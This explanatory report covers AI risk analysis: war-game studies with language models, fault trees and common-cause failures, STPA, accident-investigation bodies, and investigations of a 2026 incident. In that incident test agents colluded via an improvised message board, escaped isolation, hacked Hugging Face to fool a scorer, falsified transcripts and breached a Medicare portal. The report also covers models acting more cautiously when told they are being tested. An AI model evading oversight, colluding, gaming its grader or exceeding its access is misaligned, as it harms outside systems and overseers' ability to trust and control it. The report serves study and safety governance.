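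Rivera and colleagues had one model play all eight nations in each game. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a base version of GPT-4 with no training in safety or following instructions. All five tended to build up their nations' armed forces, even when no attack had provoked them. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in at most about one action in 500, and the base version in about one in 14. These models are now obsolete. Nobody gave the same game to human players, so the study can't show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been.

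Payne used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. By Payne's count, 20 of the 21 games involved tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The models could see the results of every earlier turn, so they could work out that restraint could lose them territory. A real leader who uses a nuclear weapon has no guarantee of gaining territory.

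The count of 20 games may also be too high, because it appears to include every action ranked at or above a tactical strike, and some of those are only threats. In one game, Claude's stated reason for threatening a strategic strike was that this meant "staying below actual nuclear use".

Payne's most striking result is that GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of the eight that had a deadline. If those six wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, there would have been only a 3 per cent chance that all of them were in games with a deadline. But each deadline came with a particular crisis, such as a threat to the regime's survival, and Payne acknowledges that the crisis itself could have caused the change. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) adds that he did not use the companies' top models.

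In the War on the Rocks game, two countries, Red and Blue, had a border dispute, and the players first set their own aims. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. Red then received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players still avoided war. Finally, Red was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, and both sides began using nuclear weapons.

They suggest the objective, rather than the model's disposition, causes escalation. They also report a rival explanation from Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who think models learn to escalate from text full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy. The writers admit a few runs can't settle the matter. Their game differed from Payne's in its aims and its free-form moves, and they don't know which of these changed the outcome.

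Payne's own games suggest that the choice of model matters as well. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns of an alliance crisis without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same crisis, under the same rules, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could separate these causes. A researcher could run the same crisis with or without an assigned objective, and with either a menu of moves or free-form moves, 50 times for each of the four combinations. Repeating this with several models would show how much of the escalation comes from the game's design and how much from the model.

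Running more games wouldn't by itself make the results true of people. Suppose a model uses nuclear weapons in 60 per cent of games and real leaders would do so in 10 per cent. After a thousand games, the researcher would know the model's rate to within about three percentage points, but would be no closer to knowing the leaders' rate.

### An AI opponent in the Arctic

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The AI's instructions gave weights to Russian institutions and penalised moves that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest at home.

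The AI was a demanding opponent. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coastguard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged footage that made the Norwegians look like aggressors. Some of NATO's players then wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared losing the public argument.

Specialists on Russia who reviewed the game thought the AI was too measured. It never made a direct nuclear threat or tried the personal contact between leaders that Russia has used in past crises. Wolfe attributes this partly to the penalty for escalation. Payne rewarded escalation and saw nuclear weapons used in almost every game, while the institute penalised it and saw none used. They used different models and crises, but an organiser can probably make the simulated Russia warlike or cautious by changing the instructions.

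The AI also made factual mistakes. It declared a safety zone under a maritime convention that doesn't provide for one, which the Latvian attaché noticed, and it offered Poland better terms for liquefied gas, which Russia doesn't sell there. This happened even though a human gamemaster was checking its output for obvious errors, so an organiser needs someone who knows the subject well enough to catch the less obvious ones.

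This was a single game, and no human team played Russia for comparison. The attachés could judge whether the AI was a challenging opponent, but neither they nor the specialists could check whether Moscow would have made the same moves.

### Exercises for people without a seat at the table

Most exercises are for officials, officers and executives, because bringing people together for hours is expensive. AI could open these exercises to far more people. A small group that met in India in 2025 built a free online prototype in which one person plays a role in an election crisis caused by misinformation. The AI narrates, controls the other characters and determines the consequences of each decision.

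A student or a charity worker could learn from this how one decision causes trouble elsewhere. It is less suitable for practising coordination, which often fails in a real crisis, because the player never has to persuade another person with a different boss and different priorities. If the characters agree as readily as Lamparth and colleagues' imaginary advisers did, the player could conclude that cooperation is easy.

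### What officials can use these games for

Models are already good enough to help people prepare. A cabinet with a plan for shutting down rogue AI agents could have models attack it in 200 games and record every way it failed. Engineers would then check which failures were possible. The models don't need to think like ministers for this, because an engineer can confirm that a water plant has no manual controls no matter who raised the problem. Using models from several companies would help, since 200 games with one model may keep producing the same dozen ideas. Officials could also practise against an AI opponent several times before a full exercise with people.

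The games are much weaker evidence of what real leaders would do. If a model playing China refuses to help in 70 per cent of games, that is no basis for telling a minister that China would refuse in 70 per cent of crises. The case for including a model is better when the government really would have one advising it. The War on the Rocks article predicts that people and AI systems will increasingly make strategic decisions together, and a game could show whether officials notice bad advice from a model.

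An AI playing a rogue AI may not show how a real one would behave, because a model's behaviour can depend heavily on whether its instructions mention a test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models to rate their willingness to start a war, from 0 to 100, in 32 situations. Telling the models in one added sentence that they were being tested for alignment with human values cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. The average fell for all 20 models.

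The factor that most affected the models' ratings also changed, from the chance of success for 17 models without the sentence to civilian deaths for 12 with it. The models were giving single ratings rather than making moves in a game, but an exercise also contains many signs that it isn't real. A model might behave better than usual because of those signs, or worse because its brief casts it as the villain. Tests that give agents working tools and internet access, like the UK AI Security Institute's, provide more direct evidence of how such systems behave, though an agent may still detect that it is being tested.

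## Tracing how a harm would come about, step by step

War games can suggest ways a plan could fail, but somebody still has to work out which failures are possible and what would stop each one. The main tools for such a teardown are fault and event trees, bow-tie diagrams, attack chains, and a newer method for finding unsafe decisions as well as broken parts.

Suppose the benefits agency from the earlier examples has handed its claims work to AI agents. It fears that criminals will use AI to submit a huge batch of false claims and that the agents will approve and pay those claims. Two automated fraud checks, both from the same supplier, examine each batch before the agents pay anything.

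### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards. The NASA manual *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) tells the analyst to find the harm's immediate causes, then the immediate causes of each of those, and so on. An analyst who skips a step can miss a cause.

Causes combine in two main ways. With an AND gate, all of them must happen. With an OR gate, any one is enough. If A and B are independent:

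- P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

The subtraction avoids counting cases where both happen twice.

The agency pays the false claims only if a batch arrives AND the first check misses it AND the second check misses it. A check can miss a batch because it doesn't recognise the fraud (6 per cent of the time) OR because someone has switched it off for maintenance (4 per cent). Each check misses about 10 per cent of batches (0.06 + 0.04 − 0.0024). If the two checks are independent, about 1 per cent of batches get past both (0.1 × 0.1).

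The agency can also use the tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that produce the harm. Once a batch has arrived, there are four, because either fault in the first check can combine with either fault in the second. If one administrator could switch off both checks, doing so by mistake would be enough to let a batch through, and the agency should remove that possibility first.

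An event tree works forwards from the arrival of the batch and branches at each safeguard. The first check stops 90 per cent of batches, the second stops another 9 per cent, and the agency pays the remaining 1 per cent. If the bank can recall the money half the time, 0.5 per cent of batches end in a permanent loss. An event tree suits an official who knows what might lead to harm, and a fault tree is better if she starts with the harm she wants to prevent.

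Both methods require a description of the system and, for numerical results, failure rates. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that a fault tree covers only the faults its analyst considers realistic, and treats every event as either a success or a failure. Analysts also cut feedback loops out of the tree. They usually leave out errors of commission, in which a person does something harmful rather than failing to act, because nobody can list all the possibilities. These gaps are serious for AI agents, which can take actions nobody expected and may react to the checks on them.

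### Safeguards that fail together

The agency's figure of 1 per cent is probably too low. If both checks use the same language model, a fraud that gets past one is likely to get past the other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, a study of software in digital control systems, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) say such a failure requires a shared cause and a coupling mechanism that makes several components fail at once. Here the cause is the new kind of fraud and the coupling mechanism is the shared model.

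The beta-factor model is the most common way to estimate the effect of shared causes. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that have a shared cause. If each of two checks fails with probability p, both fail with a probability of about βp + ((1 − β)p)². Suppose each check fails 10 per cent of the time and a fifth of those failures share a cause. Shared failures then contribute 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent, and coinciding separate failures contribute 0.08², or 0.64 per cent, for a total of about 2.6 per cent.

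This changes what the agency should buy:

| Option | Batches missed if failures are independent | Batches missed if a fifth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the two checks | 1% | 2.6% |
| Add a third copy | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Replace one check with a different design that halves the shared failures | 1% | 1.8% |

An official who assumed that the copies fail independently would buy the third one expecting it to cut the risk tenfold, but it would remove only about a fifth. At the same cost, she would do better to replace one check with another company's model, or with staff who phone a sample of claimants.

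The error from assuming that failures are independent grows when the components are more reliable. In an example from Stamatelatos and colleagues, three components each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. If 1 per cent of failures share a cause, the chance is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. So when a company says that several layers of protection make a disaster almost impossible, an official should ask what the layers have in common.

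### Bow-ties, attack chains and unsafe decisions

A bow-tie diagram puts the unwanted event in the middle, with its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The analyst then draws the barriers that should prevent the event or limit the damage. For the agency, the fraud checks would go on the left and the bank's power to recall payments on the right. The diagram fits on one page, and the analyst can write beside each barrier who is responsible for it. But a simple bow-tie doesn't show that two barriers depend on the same language model.

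An attack chain lists the steps an intruder has to take, roughly in order. The best known is the Cyber Kill Chain, which the American defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. Its seven stages run from researching the target, through delivering malicious software, to carrying out the intruder's goal. A defender who blocks any one stage stops that attempt.

The chain also gave security staff a shared vocabulary. If a bank tells a regulator that it stopped an attack at the delivery stage, the regulator knows roughly how far the intruder got. MITRE ATT&CK, a more detailed catalogue from an American nonprofit organisation, sorts attackers' methods under 14 aims, which it calls tactics. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses this catalogue but warns that real attackers may skip tactics, repeat them or change their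 order. Most chains also assume that the attacker starts outside the system. The agency's own AI agents already have access to the payment system, so if they misbehave, the early stages don't apply.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) can find harms that occur when nothing has broken. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. *E-LENS* (2025), which applies the method to AI ethics, describes the remaining steps as finding the control actions that could create a hazard and then working out what might cause them. An action can be unsafe because someone takes it, doesn't take it, takes it at the wrong time or stops too soon.

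For example, the agency's duty manager can pause all payments, but her screen shows the previous night's figures. The false claims arrive in the morning, and she sees nothing unusual and lets the payments continue. The screen, the agents and the pause button all work as designed. A fault tree might record only that she failed to press the button. With STPA, the analyst also has to ask what the manager knew when she made her decision, and this leads the analyst to the out-of-date screen.

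Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published threat scenario for an AI system and derived a list of unsafe control actions in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. A single scenario doesn't show how often these extra causes would matter in practice. STPA also produces no probabilities, so an agency could end up with a long list and little guidance on what to fix first.

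### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear power is a good test of fault and event trees because a major accident followed the first large study within four years. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts how the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. He planned to combine fault trees with operating data and add up the probabilities of a great many chains of component failures. In 1972 Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the commission, found the idea convincing but wondered whether the commission dared to try it.

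The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor regulation, published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Critics attacked its calculations so strongly that the NRC appointed an outside group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), called some of the calculations "indefensible". They also criticised the executive summary for its soothing tone and for ignoring the uncertainty.

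The reviewers couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were confident that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. According to the NRC's summary of the review, the study's staff had also ignored or evaded some good criticisms. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a MacNeil/Lehrer Report television programme, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

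People who thought the study too pessimistic also disagreed about whether its error bars were much too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's estimate of average risk was probably 12 times too high, but that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, cites the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, as accepting that the error bars were perhaps too narrow, though not necessarily by much.

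The NRC accepted the review and said, in a statement quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, that it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It also told its staff to use such methods with caution. Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

The study had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to meltdown risk, and the accident involved both. Official investigations then called for more use of risk assessment. Lewis's group had already recommended wider use of fault and event trees, and the NRC followed that advice when it issued its *Fault Tree Handbook* in 1981.

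The accident confirmed part of the study's account of what could go wrong, but one accident can't show whether a probability was right. The accident also exposed a weakness of fault trees, which usually omit errors of commission. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. This and other instruments misled the operators, who cut back the emergency cooling water that the reactor needed. This error of commission was the kind of unsafe decision that STPA is meant to find. The study had publicly warned about small leaks more than three years earlier, but a correct diagnosis was not enough to prevent the accident.

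NASA abandoned numerical risk assessment because an estimate was alarming, whereas the NRC had distrusted a reassuring one. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. The result discouraged NASA from making such estimates until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Both agencies could have kept using the analysis of weak points without believing the overall estimate.

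### Pathway models for AI

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces six risks from hazard to event to consequences, much as a bow-tie diagram does. Chin also considers where measures could interrupt each path. Upstream measures apply near the source of the risk, often while companies are developing AI, and downstream measures apply closer to the harm.

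| Risk | Hazard | Event | Where measures could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | AI with relevant capabilities | Someone releases a harmful agent | Upstream limits on AI tools; downstream defences against a pandemic |
| Cyberattack | AI that is good at hacking | Someone carries out an attack | Upstream limits on AI; downstream defences and damage control |
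| Sudden loss of control | Superintelligent AI | AI makes biological weapons and drones | Mainly upstream, by halting development in time |
| Gradual loss of control | AI that can do many kinds of work | AI displaces human labour | Mainly downstream, by managing AI's spread and meeting people's needs |
| Environmental damage | Energy-intensive data centres | Use of carbon-intensive energy rises | Upstream efficiency; downstream clean energy and carbon removal |
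| Geopolitical conflict | Unstable relations between countries | Almost anything could trigger a war | Mainly diplomacy |

The comparison shows that AI developers can't interrupt every path. For example, most people want AI that can do useful work, so governments bear much of the responsibility for preventing gradual loss of control. But Chin models only one scenario for each risk and gives no probabilities. The geopolitical model is also too vague to help much, because almost anything in it could trigger the war, which leaves no particular step to prevent.

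Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote a playbook for loss of control, which is when people can no longer effectively direct or stop AI systems. They distinguish three degrees of severity. Deviations are fairly easy to contain, while "bounded" loss of control can be contained only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and leads to the most severe outcomes possible, such as human extinction.

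The playbook concentrates on what people allow an AI system to do, because researchers don't yet understand well how a system's capabilities and tendencies could lead to loss of control. It covers the deployment context (where and for what purpose people use the system), affordances (the tools and resources it can reach) and permissions (what it may do with them). At the benefits agency, an AI agent may need to read claimants' bank details but not change them. Removing its permission to change them blocks one route to harm whether the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, malfunctioning or under a criminal's control, so the agency doesn't have to know which of these is most likely.

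The playbook's forecast is less useful. Stix and colleagues expect that, unless people manage AI's spread carefully, AI systems will probably gain enough access and ability to cause loss of control if something goes wrong. They think it highly unlikely that society would never face such a threat, but "never" sets no time limit, and they give no probabilities. A 1 per cent chance each year adds up to 63 per cent over a century, though the total would be much lower if safeguards improved. A minister would have to plan very differently for a danger in this decade than for one in the next century.

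### Putting numbers on AI-enabled cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues estimate how much AI adds to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They start with the case where AI gives attackers negligible help, then ask how each factor would change if AI could solve harder security problems. Moderate increases compound, so if AI raised all four factors by 20 per cent, expected damage would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

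With the best AI available in October 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It appeared to fall for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the apparent falls partly to the language model that supplied most of the estimates, whose ranges were often narrower than those in the baseline data.

Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. In the ransomware scenario, where they compared the two methods, the model's estimates of probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The resulting estimates of the increase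 in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues therefore advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

Their small-company scenario is still useful to trace. Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays. In this case the gang also steals a copy and threatens to publish it.

| Step | Who could interrupt it | How |
|---|---|---|
| A developer releases AI that is good at finding software flaws | The developer; government evaluators | Test it first and restrict its most dangerous uses |
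| A criminal gang gets access to it | The company that hosts the AI | Check customers and close suspicious accounts |
| The gang finds a flaw in software that the victim uses online | The software's maker | Find and repair flaws first, perhaps with the same AI |
| The gang spreads through the victim's network | The victim or its IT contractor | Limit each account's access and watch for unusual activity |
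| The gang steals and locks data | The victim | Hold less sensitive data and keep backups that the gang can't reach |
| The victim pays | Insurers, police and lawmakers | Help victims recover and discourage payment |

No single organisation can interrupt all six steps. A hosting company can close a customer's account, but it can't withdraw an open-weight model that the gang has already downloaded. Backups let the victim restore locked data, but the gang can still demand money for keeping the data secret. A government that used only this scenario to plan its spending might therefore pay for better software and network security as well as backups.

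### Using a teardown when the numbers are weak

A fault tree will always omit some paths to harm. Including them could only raise the total, so the total is a minimum even if every probability in the tree is right. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't suit entirely new kinds of attack. If nobody carries out such an attack today, the baseline is zero, and any percentage increase leaves it at zero. Analysts can find some missing paths by asking outsiders to attack the plan or by studying real incidents, but they can't know how many remain.

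Unlike faulty valves, attackers also adapt. Suppose a gang can try only one of three ways into a company, with chances of success of 30, 10 and 10 per cent. If the company cuts the chance for the easiest route to 2 per cent, the gang will switch to another, so its chance of success falls only to 10 per cent. The money the company spent on cutting the first route's chance below 10 per cent is wasted unless it also secures the other two.

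Criminals have made this kind of change. According to Murray and colleagues, the Cl0p gang used to lock and steal victims' data but now increasingly just steals it, which makes backups much less useful. The researchers' models also leave out defenders' responses, because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. A misaligned AI system could adapt as Cl0p did. If it looked for weaknesses that two safeguards share, a beta factor based on accidental failures would be too low.

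Where there is little data, analysts have to estimate probabilities by judgement, and the most common objection is that they invent the numbers. The errors also multiply. If each of Murray and colleagues' four factors were double its true value, the estimated damage would be 16 times too high. But a comparison between two safeguards can still be right despite such errors. Halving the number of attempts and halving the chance of success reduce expected damage equally, whatever the true values are, so a government can choose whichever costs less. It still needs a rough estimate of the total damage to decide whether either is worth buying.

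Officials can also work out how accurate a number has to be. For the benefits agency, a different kind of check beats a third copy if more than about 16 per cent of failures share a cause, so the agency doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 20 or 40 per cent. It could run old fraud cases through both existing checks and count how often they miss the same ones. If the result is close to 16 per cent, the two options are about equally good, and the agency can buy the cheaper one.

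## Investigating AI incidents after they happen

A teardown written in advance misses some paths to harm. After an accident, investigators know that at least one path exists, and with good records they can trace it step by step. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has done this since 1967. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport.

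### How an accident investigation works

In September 2022 a seaplane dived into the water near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people on board. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page describes the case, which shows the usual steps:

1. Secure the evidence. Investigators collect wreckage, recordings and maintenance records before anyone can lose or alter them.
2. Build a timeline. A part that controlled the seaplane's tail came apart in flight, the pilot lost control and the nose dropped.
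3. Separate the trigger from the underlying causes. A lock ring was missing, so a nut unscrewed. But maintenance practices and manuals also allowed such a mistake to go unnoticed, which put other aircraft at risk.
4. Recommend changes to whoever can make them. The NTSB asked the manufacturer to improve its guidance on the ring, warn operators about unapproved seals and clarify its instructions.
5. Track the replies. The NTSB closed these three recommendations in April 2026, over three and a half years after the crash, once it judged that the manufacturer had done enough.

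The NTSB is effective partly because it is independent of the Department of Transportation, so it can criticise the government's own safety regulators. After a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB found that the design of the airspace was an intolerable risk (*Annual Report to Congress 2025*).

The NTSB can also subpoena evidence, and it has its own laboratories for examining recorders and broken parts. It still needs manufacturers' engineers to explain their aircraft, but they only help establish the facts and take no part in the analysis. Outsiders can check much of its work because it publishes the evidence, which came to more than 19,000 pages for the Washington collision, according to AVweb's *NTSB* article on the case.

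The NTSB looks for causes and leaves liability to the courts, which are not allowed to use its conclusions in lawsuits for damages. A mechanic who skipped a check therefore risks less by admitting it, though prosecutors and regulators can still investigate him.

The NTSB can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations. In 2025 it closed 67 recommendations after acceptable action by the recipient and 9 after unacceptable action, a success rate of 88 per cent. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, written years earlier, gave a rate of almost 82 per cent since 1967. The 2025 figure leaves out recommendations that are still open, and the record varies by recipient. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reports a journalism centre's finding that the federal railway regulator had acted on only 5 of 81 recommendations.

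A thorough investigation can identify what a government should fix, but cost and politics often delay the fixes. In January 2026, the NTSB made 50 recommendations about the Washington collision. Six months later, according to AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, the agency was still urging the House and Senate to reconcile their competing bills.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

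The Biden administration created a similar body for cyberattacks in 2022. Barnabi writes in *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* that it was modelled on the NTSB. The board brought together officials and private experts. According to Gizmodo, its main cases were a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, the hacking group Lapsus$, and the 2023 break-in to email accounts hosted by Microsoft. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented that break-in.

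The Cyber Safety Review Board was weaker than the NTSB. It could not subpoena companies, and it belonged to the Department of Homeland Security, whose head could dismiss its members. In January 2025 the department's acting head dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The board was then investigating how a Chinese-backed group had hacked nine American telecommunications companies.

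One dismissed member told Axios that the board had taken a few years to settle on how to investigate (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). A former member expected that any new members would have to start almost from scratch. Senators have since urged the department to bring the board back.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and was supposed to have isolated the agents from each other and from the internet. But hundreds of them worked together to break into the code-sharing site Hugging Face.

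OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report of 26 August:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings down a shared software service, and responders find that someone has taken control of it |
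| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests after making repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI therefore had at least three warnings before the attack. It concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response, and says that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents did not know how significant the agents' communication was. The responders had repaired a damaged service without recognising that the agents using it were still a danger.

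### Two investigations of the same agents

The same day, METR published a separate account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees wrote it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood's account, which has the same title (Greenblatt, 2026), summarises this joint work, so it doesn't independently confirm METR's findings.

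| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | OpenAI's staff, with outside lawyers and security experts | Three researchers, six days on site |
| Evidence | Its own systems and records, including a review of millions of model runs | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Period | April to July | Mostly 7–13 July |
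| Scale | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories | About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack |
| Main motive | Finding solutions to the test | Learning how the test's automated scorer worked |
| Training and OpenAI's response | Covered | Outside the agreed scope |

The figures for scale don't conflict, because OpenAI's describe the damage and METR's describe the number of agents involved. The disagreement about motive matters more. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Hugging Face had also concluded that the agents were looking for answers. But METR found that within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers to any of their tasks. They thought the scorer would reject these answers as cheating, so they looked for a way to fool it. In fact, they could have got full marks by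 submitting the answers they already had.

Greenblatt adds that some agents did want solutions to particular tasks, so both motives were present. The remedy depends on which was more common. A company can reduce the temptation by keeping answers out of reach if agents mainly want answers, but agents that want to fool the scorer may attack anything that could reveal how the scorer works. The agents already had the answers, which fits METR's explanation better.

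### What caused the attack

Both investigations found that impossible tasks helped cause the incident. According to OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one outside it. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also had more time to look for a way round the rules.

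A company that fixed only the impossible tasks would remove the trigger but leave the underlying causes. OpenAI found these in training, where models had sometimes earned rewards for getting round broken tools or sharing information through improvised channels. The first habit became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and the second became more serious. An agent with these habits might misbehave whenever a customer gives it a task it can't complete.

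OpenAI says the instructions and software it uses for its coding product cut such break-ins by more than 99 per cent in preliminary experiments. METR did not check this claim because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

The agreement also excluded OpenAI's investigation and its planned remedies. METR's report therefore can't explain why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, which is probably the question an accident board would pursue hardest. OpenAI reports the decision without explaining it, though it says it is still reviewing its response.

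### How independent the outside investigation was

METR's team had unusually good access for outsiders. OpenAI let them read the agents' private reasoning and invited them back twice when they needed more data. But they could only request records, while the NTSB can demand them. OpenAI also set the dates, added one of the seven agreed questions and could remove any non-public information from the report. The team says OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

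METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it values at about $400,000. The team also admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings. An accident board doesn't face this problem, because airlines can't choose whether to be investigated.

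Investigators also had to allow for deliberate falsification of the evidence, which isn't a concern with a damaged flight recorder. METR estimates that agents had deliberately falsified small parts of more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the cases it found were obvious tests, and it saw no successful attempt to rewrite records afterwards. It can't rule one out, partly because the agents gained more access to OpenAI's systems after the period it studied.

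There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not be sure that it never lied. They checked what they could by hand. A future team could have models from different companies analyse the same transcripts, then examine the cases where the models disagree.

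### What companies and officials did next

OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the main model involved and models derived from it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on 26 August that the company was still pausing some work and had delayed the release of its next model, Astra. By then, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during tests.

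OpenAI is also extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But staff had already received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the test continue, so the more important change is a rule that staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI is also setting out who may stop a test and which kinds of behaviour staff must report to senior colleagues.

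The Decoder reports that METR has called on companies across the AI industry to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

Officials also began investigating the breach. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, other states asked it to preserve documents, and a Senate subcommittee held the September hearing at which Kokotajlo testified. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over evidence that METR could only request. But an inquiry into who broke the law gives a company's lawyers good reason to limit what its staff say. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped OpenAI investigate, worked for OpenAI's outside lawyers, an arrangement companies often use to keep findings confidential. To get candid evidence, a government could set up a separate safety investigation,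 as governments do for aircraft accidents.

### The Medicare portal and the cost of late disclosure

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched its records for similar incidents. It found that on 19 June, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent obtained non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

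Government documents tabled in November show where the time went, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*:

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare | At least 29 days |
| From the email to staff seeing it | Almost 36 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hearing of it | 9 days |

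OpenAI did not warn Services Australia about the flaw in its portal during the 83 days before the email, and anyone else who found the flaw in that time could have used it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might not have been discovered without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Evidence can also be lost during a long delay, since many organisations delete their computer logs after a few months.

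The delay also reduced trust in OpenAI. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. He also objected that it had written to a public mailbox instead of contacting the government directly. His government set up a task force that will consider, among other things, whether anyone committed a crime.

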